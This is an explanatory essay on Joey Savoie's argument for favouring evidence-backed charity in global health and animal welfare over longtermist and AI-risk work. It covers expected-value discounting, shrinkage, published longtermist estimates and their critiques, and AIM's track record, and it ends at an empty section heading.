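# Joey Savoie's case for evidence-based charity over longtermist and AI-risk work

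## Joey Savoie's work and his position in outline

Joey Savoie starts charities and advises donors. He belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. His best-known project is Charity Entrepreneurship, now Ambitious Impact (AIM), an incubator for new charities in fields such as global health and farmed animal welfare. In recent years many people in the movement have turned to the far future, especially the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Savoie accepts that people who will live thousands of years from now matter, but he thinks founders and donors usually do better to work on poverty, health and animals, because the evidence there is much stronger.

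### Career

Savoie often explains his motives with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which you decide how a society should work without knowing which person in it you will be. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he recalls that he and four friends signed a paper copy of the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate a share of one's income. The pledge was one of his first long-term charitable commitments.

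He co-founded Charity Science, which raised money that highly effective charities would not otherwise have received, and then Charity Science Health, which used mobile-phone reminders and other behavioural nudges to raise vaccination rates in India. In June 2018 he and Karolina Sarek founded AIM, as Sarek recounts in *Charity Entrepreneurship's 2020 Research Plans*. AIM's researchers look for promising charity ideas. The organisation then recruits would-be founders, pairs them up, trains them for about two months and helps them get a first grant, which averaged £100,000 by 2025. After that the new charity is independent. Savoie likens the model to Y Combinator, the American start-up accelerator. By his own count in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, a September 2025 question session, the resulting charities had reached more than 75 million people and a billion animals.

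In March 2025 Savoie announced that he would step down as AIM's chief executive, saying that the organization was stable and that he was better suited to being a founder. Samantha Kagel, previously AIM's chief programs officer, succeeded him on 1 December 2025, according to AIM (2025).

Savoie's next venture, which he describes in *My Career Plan* (January 2026), is Elevate Philanthropy, a small consultancy for foundations and donors. He wants projects of 30 to 300 hours whose results several funders can use, such as an evaluation system that he builds for one foundation and then publishes for others. In February 2026 he published *Twice As Good*, a guide to grantmaking that takes its examples of what a million dollars can do from global health, farmed animals and climate policy. He had earlier written a handbook for founders, *How to launch a high-impact nonprofit* (2021), with Patrick Stadler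 and Antonia Shann. Savoie said in *I wrote a book about philanthropy*, his announcement of the new book, that he had always been more optimistic about teaching donors tools and methods than about telling them which cause to support.

### Effective altruism, expected value and longtermism

In Clearer Thinking's *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* (2023), Savoie told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg that almost anyone would agree with the one-sentence version of effective altruism. He thinks the movement is distinguished by its further assumptions about ethics and how to handle evidence, and by its willingness to change its answer. He described communism as an answer to the question of how to do the most good, and effective altruism as closer to the question itself. Its members therefore argue a great deal about cause areas, the broad problems that charity can address. In *Cause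 X guide* (2019), Savoie listed four established cause areas: global poverty, factory-farmed animals, existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential), and building up the movement itself. He suggested that others might matter just as much.

Expected value (EV) is the movement's usual tool for comparing such different things. To find it, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If one grant has a 90% chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise saves nobody, its expected value is 90 lives. If another has a 1% chance of saving 20,000 lives, its expected value is 200. A donor who considers only expected value picks the second, although it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

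The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines longtermism, in *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism*, roughly as the view that making the far future go better ought to rank among our most important moral aims. Strong longtermism holds that what is best to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. Greenberg put the basic argument to Savoie in three steps. First, people in the far future matter even though they do not exist yet, just as our lives already mattered a thousand years ago. Second, if humanity avoids extinction, there will probably be an enormous number of them. Third, if anything we do now can change the probability that humanity survives or flourishes, multiplying that change by the number of people gives a result that outweighs everything else.

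As a made-up example, suppose the future could hold a trillion people (10¹²) and a $10 million project cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million (10⁻⁶). The expected gain is 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶, or a million lives at $10 each. A questioner in the 2025 session with Savoie cited a figure of about €5,500 per life saved by malaria nets, based on data from the charity evaluator GiveWell. On these numbers, the extinction project is expected to save several hundred times as many lives as nets for the same money. But if the project cuts the risk by only one in a billion, the expected gain falls to a thousand lives at $10,000 each, and nets save more. Nobody has measured which probability is closer to the truth, or whether the project might do harm.

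### What he accepts and what he disputes

Savoie accepts the first step of Greenberg's argument, that unborn people have a moral claim on us. He said he "totally" thinks that people in the far future matter. Most of his concerns, he told Greenberg, are "epistemic in nature", meaning that they are about what we can know from the evidence and the kinds of argument that longtermists rely on.

He disagrees with the third step for two reasons. First, he doubts the probability. He asks how narrow a set of outcomes a project is betting on, how confident anyone can be of affecting them, and how well past attempts to shape the distant future have worked. Second, he does not think that multiplying a tiny, half-invented probability by a vast payoff is a good way to make decisions. He treats expected value as one tool among several, and he gives evidence weight only if it clears a certain threshold.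 He also said that he had gone into the longtermist arguments in some depth and that "a lot of the assumptions don't hold", but in the interview he did not explain which ones fail or why.

AIM had taken the same position three years earlier. In 2020 Charity Entrepreneurship announced eight recommended ideas for new charities, including self-help workbooks for people with depression or anxiety, better-oxygenated water for farmed shrimp, and campaigns against lead paint. A reader on the forum asked why none of them concerned the long-term future. AIM replied, writing as "we", that it did not think longtermist projects had the highest impact, "for epistemic not ethical reasons". The reply is good evidence of AIM's position at the time, but it should not be read as a personal statement by Savoie.

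Savoie does not seem to have written a single essay setting out a full case against longtermism. The twenty posts listed on his forum page, dated November 2024 to March 2026, deal with funding rounds, incubators, the animal movement and philanthropy. Readers have to piece together his case from the interview, scattered comments and one long post about how to choose causes. That post does not mention the far future or AI, so applying it to them is a reconstruction.

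### A short list instead of a winner

In his November 2024 post *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization*, Savoie argues that most of the charity world prioritises far too little and that effective altruists often prioritise too much. He would like the movement to keep about five top cause areas, though he admits that the number is fairly arbitrary and does not name them.

Part of Savoie's reasoning is that some charities are much easier to compare than others. It is easy to compare two malaria charities that both prevent child deaths, or health charities that measure their results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Comparing health with income is harder. GiveWell sets the exchange rate using surveys of donors, recipients and staff, and Savoie thinks an evaluator who gave income four times as much weight could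 choose quite different charities that were just as defensible. He considers it close to impossible to compare shrimp welfare with malaria nets, because the answer depends on whether shrimp are sentient and on how to weigh a promising estimate against a solid body of trials. He says you can tell a mountain from a hill at a distance, but you may not be able to tell which of two mountains is taller. He is therefore happy to rule out donkey sanctuaries but does not think anyone can name the one best cause.

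A commenter who agreed with most of the post objected to this part. The commenter worried about people stringing together "plausible" assumptions without defending any of them as a best guess, and wanted somebody to argue that income really deserves four times the weight. The complaint is reasonable, because a different weight can be possible without being equally likely, and a donor still has to choose one.

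The practical part of Savoie's case does not depend on cause areas being so hard to compare. A new charity needs founders, an idea and funding, and each cause area has a limited supply of all three. Savoie argues that if AIM launched ten animal charities a year, the weakest two would be much worse than the best two, and most of the ten would not find long-term funding. He suspects that more than three to five new charities a year in one area would compete with each other for talent, money and mentors. So even someone who thinks animal charities are better on average should ask whether the tenth animal charity would be better than the first charity for humans.

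Savoie made the same point about money to Clearer Thinking. He said that if a funder with $100 million decides that mental health is the best cause, the first $10 million will do much more good per dollar than the next $90 million. In his experience, talent runs out first, because only so many very able people want to work on any one problem, and after that the money goes to mediocre projects. He also favors a short list of causes because the movement arrived at its present ones largely by historical accident and may have missed a better one, and because a movement that already works on several will find it easier to add another.

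Savoie wants large funders, incubators and the movement as a whole to spread their efforts across causes, but he does not ask the same of individuals. One commenter on the post argued that people underrate specialisation, because the returns to being at the frontier of a field are so high, and that two half-time jobs in different causes are unlikely to beat one full-time job. The commenter thought the same applies to donations, since people are the best judges of giving opportunities in the field they work in. Savoie largely agrees. He had told Greenberg that he wants each of AIM's charities to commit fully to its own cause and that a person planning a long career may do well to pick one.

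Savoie doubts that backing only your best guess, when you are just 51% sure of it, would produce more good in practice, because returns fall so fast. He adds that unless you have spent a great deal of time on the question, you have little reason to favour your ethical theory or way of weighing evidence over everyone else's. He returns to the veil of ignorance and asks how you would want donors to behave if you could have been anyone, with anyone's assumptions. Your own values have probably changed before and may change again. In the interview he also described a "moral parliament", in which you give each ethical view seats according to how plausible you find it and let the views' representatives bargain. On that approach, it makes sense to spread your giving somewhat even where returns do not fall.

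This argument is more persuasive about values than about facts. "51% sure that A is best" leaves out how much better A would be. If A is slightly better than B when you are right and slightly worse when you are wrong, splitting the money sacrifices little expected value. But if A is a thousand times better when you are right, someone who maximizes expected value will back A even at 5% confidence.

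Savoie acknowledges that his argument from limited founders and funding works only if the top causes do roughly similar amounts of good. If the tenth charity in a field does a tenth as much good as the first, the field has to be more than ten times better than its rival before its tenth charity beats the rival's first. If the field is better "by a factor of thousands", falling returns hardly matter and the tenth charity may well win. Savoie calls the claim that any field is that much better "bold and unsupported". But longtermist arithmetic tends to produce factors of thousands, and his supporting examples are about donkeys, shrimp, malaria and income. Against a longtermist, then, the case for a short list also needs his separate argument that such estimates should not be taken at face value.

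Some estimates show large differences in cost-effectiveness even among the causes Savoie favours. One commenter estimated that campaigns to get hens out of cages are 462 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities and that the Shrimp Welfare Project is about 64,300 times as cost-effective, and asked what Savoie would change in those calculations to bring the multiples below three. The figure for hens relies on an estimate by the research group Rethink Priorities of a chicken's welfare range, roughly how much better or worse its life can go compared with a human's. The commenter calculated that estimating this range from the number of neurons instead would reduce 462 to 2.44. This fits Savoie's remark that changing a single number in a simple cost-effectiveness estimate may change which cause it favours. The commenter drew the opposite lesson, because animal campaigns came out far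 ahead on eleven of the group's twelve models. Another participant replied that most of the twelve reweight the same behavioural data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

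## Why he discounts uncertain expected-value estimates, and the longtermist replies

Savoie discounts such multiples because he thinks an expected-value calculation is only a model, and he expects models based on weak evidence to exaggerate. In September 2025 a forum user asked what he would do if expected value strongly favored one cause and his other methods did not. Savoie replied that he would not trade away "true" expected value, but that in practice people only have models of it, and he doubts those models most when they disagree with other evidence. He said he was comfortable with risk but discounted for uncertainty, because he thinks uncertain effects tend to shrink toward zero once better evidence arrives.

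### His rules for using estimates

In the 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, Savoie said he might supplement an expected-value calculation with expert opinion and a model that scores an option on several weighted factors without multiplying them together. He looks for options that seem solid on at least 80% of the tools he uses, which he calls a "convergence of many models". He probably would not do a project that has an enormous expected value but looks bad in every other way.

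Savoie's evidence threshold is stricter than the discount he described in 2025, which still gives a discounted claim some weight. He thinks many longtermist arguments fall below the threshold and so count for nothing, "regardless of the EV at the end of the tunnel". He did not tell Greenberg where the threshold lies or how to tell whether a claim meets it.

Savoie also prefers small models. He tells AIM's charities that he would rather see five well-cited inputs than 45 inputs, half of them guesses. Errors compound when a model multiplies its inputs. If it multiplies 22 guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about 26. But a small model can also hide uncertainty, because leaving out an effect amounts to assuming that it is zero. AIM tries to include a side effect only if it would change the total by about 10%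 or more after adjusting for uncertainty. A longtermist would answer that effects on the far future easily meet that threshold, so the disagreement is about how large the adjustment should be.

In a 2024 forum comment, Savoie said roughly how much he would discount a weaker cost-effectiveness estimate: by more than a factor of ten even when it came from the same organisation and used similar methods, and by what could be a factor of a thousand or more across different organisations and methods. He was confident, for example, that AIM's best animal charities were not 379 times as good as a top GiveWell charity, whatever a first calculation suggested. In another comment, he said that with less than five hours he would always find a weighted scoring model more useful than a cost-effectiveness analysis, because one mistake does more damage in a cost-effectiveness analysis. He was much less sure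 of this with 50 hours.

### Karnofsky's two posts

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, had set out the reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and you also make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you compare only the two numbers, you fund the research and let the child drown. Karnofsky thinks it is a mistake to give a guess the same weight as a solid estimate.

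He explains the remedy with a beer-rating website that gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, then adds the real ones. A beer with one five-star review gets about 3.8 stars, and one with a hundred gets about 4.9. The same method, called shrinkage, works for expected-value estimates. You start with a prior, which is what you expected before you saw the estimate, and move toward the estimate only as far as it is reliable. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. In the comments he added that expected value is fine as a goal, but that explicit calculations of it usually mislead because they are too hard to do well. Savoie gave much the same answer in 2025.

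Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a few dollars and threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, a large enough number of victims seems to make paying worthwhile. Karnofsky assumes the possible error is as big as the claim. If the claim is X times the usual spread in how much good your actions do, the formula shrinks it to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by making the threat bigger.

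In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research towards space colonisation. A "sequence" thinker makes a best guess at every step and multiplies the guesses together. This person then cuts the space charity's score by 95% because the estimate is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the charity's competence, by 80% because experts favour the vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have better track records. These cuts divide the score by 8,000, but the original number was so large that the space charity still scores higher.

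A "cluster" thinker considers a question from several perspectives and gives more weight to those whose conclusions would probably hold up as we learn more. Such a thinker gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. Karnofsky calls this "sandboxing". Savoie used the same word in the interview, and in a forum comment he praised GiveWell's old posts on the subject.

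### A worked example

Savoie gave no formula for his cuts, so the numbers here are illustrative. You can measure each charity's cost-effectiveness as a multiple of a top charity's and put the multiples on a log₁₀ scale, where 1x is 0, 10x is 1 and 1,000x is 3. If you start with a bell-shaped prior centred on 1x with a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale, you expect about two thirds of charities to fall between 0.3x and 3x.

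Now someone gives you an estimate of 379x, which is 2.58 on the log scale, with an error spread of 1, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The weight on the estimate is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. Multiplying 2.58 by 0.2 gives 0.52, which is 3.3x. This is the median, so you now think the true figure is as likely to be above 3.3x as below it. The mean is higher, at 5.6x, because a few very large values pull it up.

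| Prior spread | Estimate | Error spread | Weight on estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 379x | 1 | 20% | 3.3x | 5.6x |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000x | 3 | 2.7% | 1.5x | 2.8x |
| 2 | 1,000,000x | 3 | 31% | 70x | 108,000x |

With the narrow prior, an estimate of a million times with a very large possible error leaves a charity with a lower adjusted estimate than the estimate of 379 times does. The adjustment in the first row cuts the estimate by a factor of about 115, which is within the range Savoie mentioned. But the last row combines the second row's estimate and error with the wide prior, and the mean is 108,000x. Expected value is the mean, so someone with the wide prior should still back the speculative project, even after shrinking the estimate.

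Before anyone has estimated anything, the wide prior has a mean of about 40,000x, because it allows a small chance of very large multiples. Few people would say that a charity they know nothing about is, on average, 40,000 times as good as a top one. A longtermist could reply that this is the wrong comparison, since projects that might prevent extinction do vary that much.

David Barry made a similar point about spread in the comments on GiveWell's 2011 post. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that only the best 5% of them do this well. A typical one would then spend about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

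### Greaves and MacAskill's calculation

Longtermists who disagree with Savoie think that work to improve the far future does more good even on cautious numbers. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill treat malaria nets as roughly the best use of money for the next hundred years, at about $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare nets with three ways of reducing existential risk, using three estimates of the number of future people. The smallest, 10¹⁴, is based on ten billion people per century for a million years on Earth. The main estimate, 10²⁴, includes some chance that humanity will settle space or create conscious digital minds.

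| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The asteroid figures have the best evidence. Astronomers put the remaining chance of a collision with an asteroid more than 10 km wide at about 1 in 150 million over the next century, and NASA has already run a survey that shows roughly what detection costs. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur.

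On the smallest estimate of the future's size, only AI work beats bed nets. A longtermist who does not want to rely on space settlement or digital minds therefore has to rely on the estimate for AI work, which has the least evidence behind it and is the kind of claim Savoie's threshold excludes. Asteroid detection would probably come closer to meeting his threshold, but it beats bed nets only if the future is much larger.

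The main estimate also makes it very easy for a project to qualify. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a forum essay that uses Karnofsky's 2014 argument to criticize Greaves and MacAskill, calculates that with 10²⁴ future people, spending the entire US GDP to reduce existential risk by 0.0000000000005% would be as cost-effective as nets.

### Whether shrinkage assumes the answer

A longtermist can fairly complain that a narrow prior decides the question in advance. With a spread of 0.5, a charity 1,000 times as good as a top one is six standard deviations from the centre and has a chance of about one in a billion under that prior. Nobody knows enough about charity to be that sure. Karnofsky justified a sceptical prior on the grounds that the more GiveWell investigated cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unwarranted optimism it found. That is good evidence about the sort of charity GiveWell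 was studying, but much weaker evidence about work to prevent extinction, where hardly anyone has been able to compare an estimate with a result.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, agreed with Karnofsky in 2011 that estimates need shrinking and said Giving What We Can already did this informally. But he disagreed about the shape of the prior. Bell curves, on an ordinary or a log scale, give very little probability to extreme values, and Ord said they were the wrong distributions for cases like Pascal's mugging. If extreme values are more common than a bell curve allows, a huge estimate can remain large after it is shrunk.

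Greaves and MacAskill also argue that uncertainty about the size of the future makes its expected size larger. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies their smallest estimate by about a hundred. Savoie said that uncertain effects usually end up closer to nothing. He may well be right about what a typical project achieves, but that would not show that the future is likely to be small. A project could be very unlikely to work and still do an enormous amount of good if it did.

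To show how pessimistic about AI work someone would have to be to favor bed nets, they combine 10¹⁴ future people with a 0.001% risk of catastrophe and suppose that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. That saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets do. They call these beliefs unreasonable, but they acknowledge that the point is contentious and that their numbers are among the weakest parts of their case. This reply does answer Savoie's discount, because he can't reject their conclusion by shrinking the estimate unless he defends numbers about that low, rather than merely calling the estimate uncertain.

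### Thresholds and tiny probabilities

Savoie's evidence threshold can also treat similar projects very differently. Suppose two projects might each save a million lives, but the evidence for one is slightly above the threshold and the evidence for the other is slightly below it. Savoie would take the first seriously and treat the second as worthless, although one more study could reverse their positions. And giving no weight to a poorly understood danger means acting as though its probability were zero, which is a very confident estimate.

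Karnofsky's version avoids this jump, because an argument gains weight gradually as it becomes more robust. It also allows longtermist arguments to gain weight through research. In the 2014 post, he says he at first resisted longtermists' views about the worst global risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, and that he took them more seriously when he learned how much research lay behind them. Savoie could drop the hard threshold, keep a steep discount for weak evidence, and lose very little of his case.

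Greaves and MacAskill add that if the evidence is too thin to act on, society could pay for research to improve it, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. This answers the threshold well, because a claim that gets no weight today may still be worth investigating. But it supports research into longtermist projects more than it supports the projects, and it helps only if the research can settle some of the open questions.

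Longtermists also have a more theoretical reply, about what philosophers call fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defines it as the view that for any modest guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed benefit. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson thinks our intuitions about small chances are poor. He cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

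One of Wilkinson's arguments, which he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. Accepting another tiny drop in probability to save vastly more lives seems better again, and so on. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To reject that conclusion, you have to say that at some point no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in probability. Wilkinson grants that some people will readily accept this.

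He considers other consequences more damaging. People who reject fanaticism may have to rank two pairs of gambles differently even though the pairs have the same structure, or let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as how life went in ancient Egypt. Christian Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), likewise argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up one of three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. But Tarsney says a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious premises.

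These arguments mostly don't address Savoie's objection. Wilkinson takes the probability as given and asks what you should do, whereas Savoie doubts that anyone knows it. He could accept everything Wilkinson says, agree that he should maximise true expected value, and still refuse to fund a project because he does not believe the estimate. The forum essay gives the similar example of a person who buys an index fund instead of the shares that look best. That person may still be maximising expected wealth, because most people are bad at picking shares and a sensible prior takes that into account.

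The 80% rule is more open to objection. If Savoie means that a project must pass most of his tests even when its probability and payoff are known, he is limiting how much a large payoff can count, and he faces Wilkinson's paradoxes. In the interview he defended his approach as a useful heuristic and did not claim that it was sound in theory. It is a reasonable heuristic for people who often make mistakes in their models, though it will sometimes reject the best project.

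Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that longtermism depends on absurdly small chances. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI work reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is larger than the risk of about one in a million that people wear cycle helmets to guard against. A donor with $10,000 reduces the risk by only about one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that this may be small enough for the worry about fanaticism to matter. Savoie advises donors who give widely varying amounts, so the reply works better for his larger clients than for his smaller ones.

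### Thorstad's smaller estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermist estimates are too high even if you accept expected value as a way of choosing. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that if humanity survives this century, it still has to survive the ones after it. If every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, the expected value of the future, given that we get through this century's dangers, is v/r. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk lowers it by f × r, so the gain is (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Removing all of this century's risk would then be worth no more than one extra century of human life.

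Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures are much lower in a model like this, because continuing risk in later centuries reduces the value of surviving this one. If there are ten billion lives per century and the total extinction risk is 20% in every century, the expected future contains 50 billion lives. Spending $1 billion to reduce this century's risk by 1 in 100,000 would then save 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100. That is twice as good as nets, but their main estimate was a trillion lives per $100. With a risk of 1% per century, surviving this one is worth more, and the figure rises to one life per $100, or 40 times as good as nets.

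Longtermists usually reply that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall sharply if we get through it. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, the same spending would save about 10,000 lives per $100. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a steep and lasting fall. He also objects to calculations that assume humanity will grow to fill all the space available. Greaves and MacAskill themselves mention that richer societies tend to have fewer children and that some writers expect the population to shrink after 2100.

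Thorstad's work suggests which longtermist assumptions might fail, as Savoie thinks some do, without relying on an evidence threshold or a narrow prior. But even with a 20% risk in every century, AI work still comes out ahead of nets in this calculation if $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. To put nets ahead, Savoie would have to show that the 1% figure is at least double the true one. He has good reason to question it, because it is a guess.

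## Feedback loops and track records as reasons for choosing a cause

Savoie's second argument is that people should favour causes with good feedback loops, where results come in soon enough to correct the work or stop it. If early estimates are as unreliable as he thinks, it is very important to find the errors quickly. A charity that texts parents about vaccinations can count within months how many children turned up. If few did, it can rewrite the messages, try another district or close. A charity that wants to improve life in the year 2300 may base its whole plan on a mistake that nobody notices, and its staff and donors will continue with the plan.

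Savoie told Clearer Thinking that good feedback loops catch problems earlier, and that without them problems build up until there is "a really major crash". He put himself in the movement's "classic" camp, which works on animal welfare, poverty and other problems with measurable results, and he thinks these fields are less likely to have such a crash.

To illustrate the value of feedback, suppose a funder backs ten projects at equal cost, of which two do a lot of good and eight do nothing. If results arrive after two years, the funder can move all the money to the two good projects. Each pound then does five times as much good, as long as those projects can use the extra money well. Without results, the funder keeps paying for all ten. A gain of this size can lift a field with feedback above one that looked two or three times as good at the start, but not above one that really was a thousand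 times as good. This argument therefore also depends on Savoie's doubts about such large multiples.

### FTX and the cost of failure

Savoie's example of a crash was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud and money laundering, as the philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) recounts. Greenberg recalled an interview in which Bankman-Fried said he would accept a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each such bet raises expected value by 2%. Ten in a row raise it by 22%, but leave about a 0.1% chance that anything survives. Savoie replied that people make their biggest mistakes when they break ordinary ethical norms for the sake of some massive benefit.

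FTX is a weak example for Savoie's point about feedback. It was a company, not a charity for the far future, and it had plenty of feedback, since prices moved by the minute and customers could ask for their money back. Fraudulent accounts hid its losses, and nobody had the power to check those accounts. A malaria charity can have the same problems. The case better supports Savoie's narrower calls for better governance, fewer assumptions about future funding, and more donors who make their own decisions.

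Savoie did not want people to become more cautious about everything. When a new charity fails, he said, the loss is two founders' time for two years and maybe half a million dollars, which is acceptable because a few charities do so much good. Figures he gave later on the forum are roughly consistent with this. It might cost AIM $150,000 to get a charity started and another $150,000 in seed funding, and the charity may then need about $300,000 a year for three more years. A failing charity would therefore use about $600,000 if it closed after its second year, or $1.2 million if it continued for all four.

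The loss therefore stays small only if weak charities close, but Savoie told Greenberg that most charities "limp along" instead, often on less than $50,000 a year. He also thinks a weak charity can do net harm by taking donations from a better one, so the loss can exceed the money spent.

### Looking for a historical record

Savoie's request for a track record of past attempts to shape the future is fair. Although nobody can wait 300 years for results, we can look at how people's plans from that long ago turned out. He did not offer such a record himself, so his request is not yet evidence that longtermist work fails.

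The record would be hard to compile. We remember the founders of religions and constitutions that lasted and have mostly forgotten people whose plans failed, so famous cases make success look too common. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the people we remember. A forum user asked Vasco Grilo, who often writes there about comparing causes, how much of the first Christian missionaries' impact came before the year 200. Grilo guessed that most of it did, because the missionaries probably only sped up changes that would have happened within about a century anyway. Someone who thinks Christianity would have died out without them would give a very different answer.

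A longtermist can add that preventing extinction is easier than steering a society for centuries, since later generations don't have to keep carrying out the plan. If so, failed utopias would be weak evidence against work on asteroids or pandemics. But it would still be hard to tell whether a particular project had reduced the risk.

### How AIM tests its charities

AIM tries to find out cheaply whether an idea works. During the training, founders usually choose a partner and one of the ideas that AIM has researched. Savoie says the choice of co-founders predicts a charity's success better than anything else AIM can track, including the idea. Founders also learn to judge cost-effectiveness evidence and write a one-year plan, then pitch to a network of seed funders. About 85% of participants get their first year funded, according to Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that interviewed AIM's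 new chief executive in 2026. Ula Zarosa's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) reports seed grants of $50,000 to $200,000 and 23 new charities in four years.

Savoie prefers independent charities to one organisation with many departments, like Oxfam, because a weak charity can fail on its own. He advises founders to concentrate on a project for a couple of years and reassess it on a date they set in advance. A co-founder of one of AIM's animal charities recalls that AIM also taught founders to decide beforehand what would count as failure. The co-founder credits this advice for Healthier Hens, another AIM charity, deciding to shut down.

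The next stage is harder to fund because a charity has early results but not the track record that large funders want. Ambitious Impact calls this the "valley of death". It asks donors for grants of $50,000 to $300,000 for improvements, expansion, and monitoring and evaluation. If this goes well, an outside evaluator such as GiveWell may take the charity on.

### What AIM's record measures

In 2023 Savoie said that out of five AIM charities, internal assessments typically find that two are big successes, two are unclear and one shuts down. He counted a charity as a big success if it was leading its field or on its way to a recommendation from a charity evaluator. In September 2025 he said that about a third of AIM's charities become leaders in their field, compared with roughly a tenth of those that others in the movement start. The two definitions differ slightly, so the drop from two in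 five to about a third doesn't necessarily mean that AIM got worse.

Both sets of figures come from AIM. A commenter on Zarosa's report called its success rates "implausibly good" and agreed with Savoie that an outside evaluation would be useful. Another forum user worried that the reasoning was circular, because AIM picks an idea for its high estimated impact and may then use much the same estimate to call the charity a success. Savoie accepted that this was a real concern and thought the best test was whether evaluators with no reason to favour AIM would rank its charities among the best in the world.

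Savoie also admits that part of AIM's advantage is "reputational", because some funders prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere. In another comment, he guessed that a charismatic founder can raise about twice as much money as an equally talented but uncharismatic one. These advantages are a problem for any argument that relies on feedback in charity. Customers tell a business when its product is bad, but a charity gets its money from donors, who may never meet the people it is supposed to help, so it can grow for years without doing them much good.

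The number of people reached is also a poor measure of benefit. AIM's total of 75 million may count someone who heard a health message the same as a child who received a life-saving treatment. AIM spent £3.95 million in the year to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*, but this understates the cost of reaching those people because it excludes the charities' own budgets.

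HealthLearn shows how much a charity's reach can differ from its benefit. It gives online training to health workers in developing countries, and was one of four charities in *Presenting*, Charity Entrepreneurship's announcement of its early 2023 launches. In Ambitious Impact's *Impact Review*, a collection of updates by the charities themselves, HealthLearn reports reaching more than 11,000 health workers and estimates that it is 24 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. For a patient to benefit, a worker has to learn something new, remember it, and treat someone differently whose health depends on it. The cost-effectiveness estimate has to account for all of those steps. A quiz can test what workers learned the same day, but finding out whether patients do better takes a much larger study.

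Lafiya Nigeria, which supplies contraceptive injections, reports in the same collection that it has distributed 250,000 doses and reached 130,000 women. A dose lasts about three months, so this is an average of roughly six months of protection per woman. Estimating the benefit would also require knowing how many of the women would have used another contraceptive anyway.

Outside funding is better evidence. In February 2025 GiveWell gave $247,118 to Spiro, another AIM charity, for a programme in Pakistan that addresses tuberculosis among people who live with a tuberculosis patient. The grant shows that a demanding evaluator found the work promising, but not that the programme has succeeded.

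GiveWell also looks for its own mistakes. It began checking disease figures against several sources, which led it to make about $34 million in grants it probably wouldn't otherwise have made and to turn down about $14 million it probably would have approved, according to its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. It also cut its estimate for vitamin A programmes by about 15% where they overlap with an antibiotic programme. Its staff now review past grants in "lookbacks", which they described in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). Savoie has this kind of correction in mind, and it is much easier to make when there is data on deaths.

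### Effects that nobody measures

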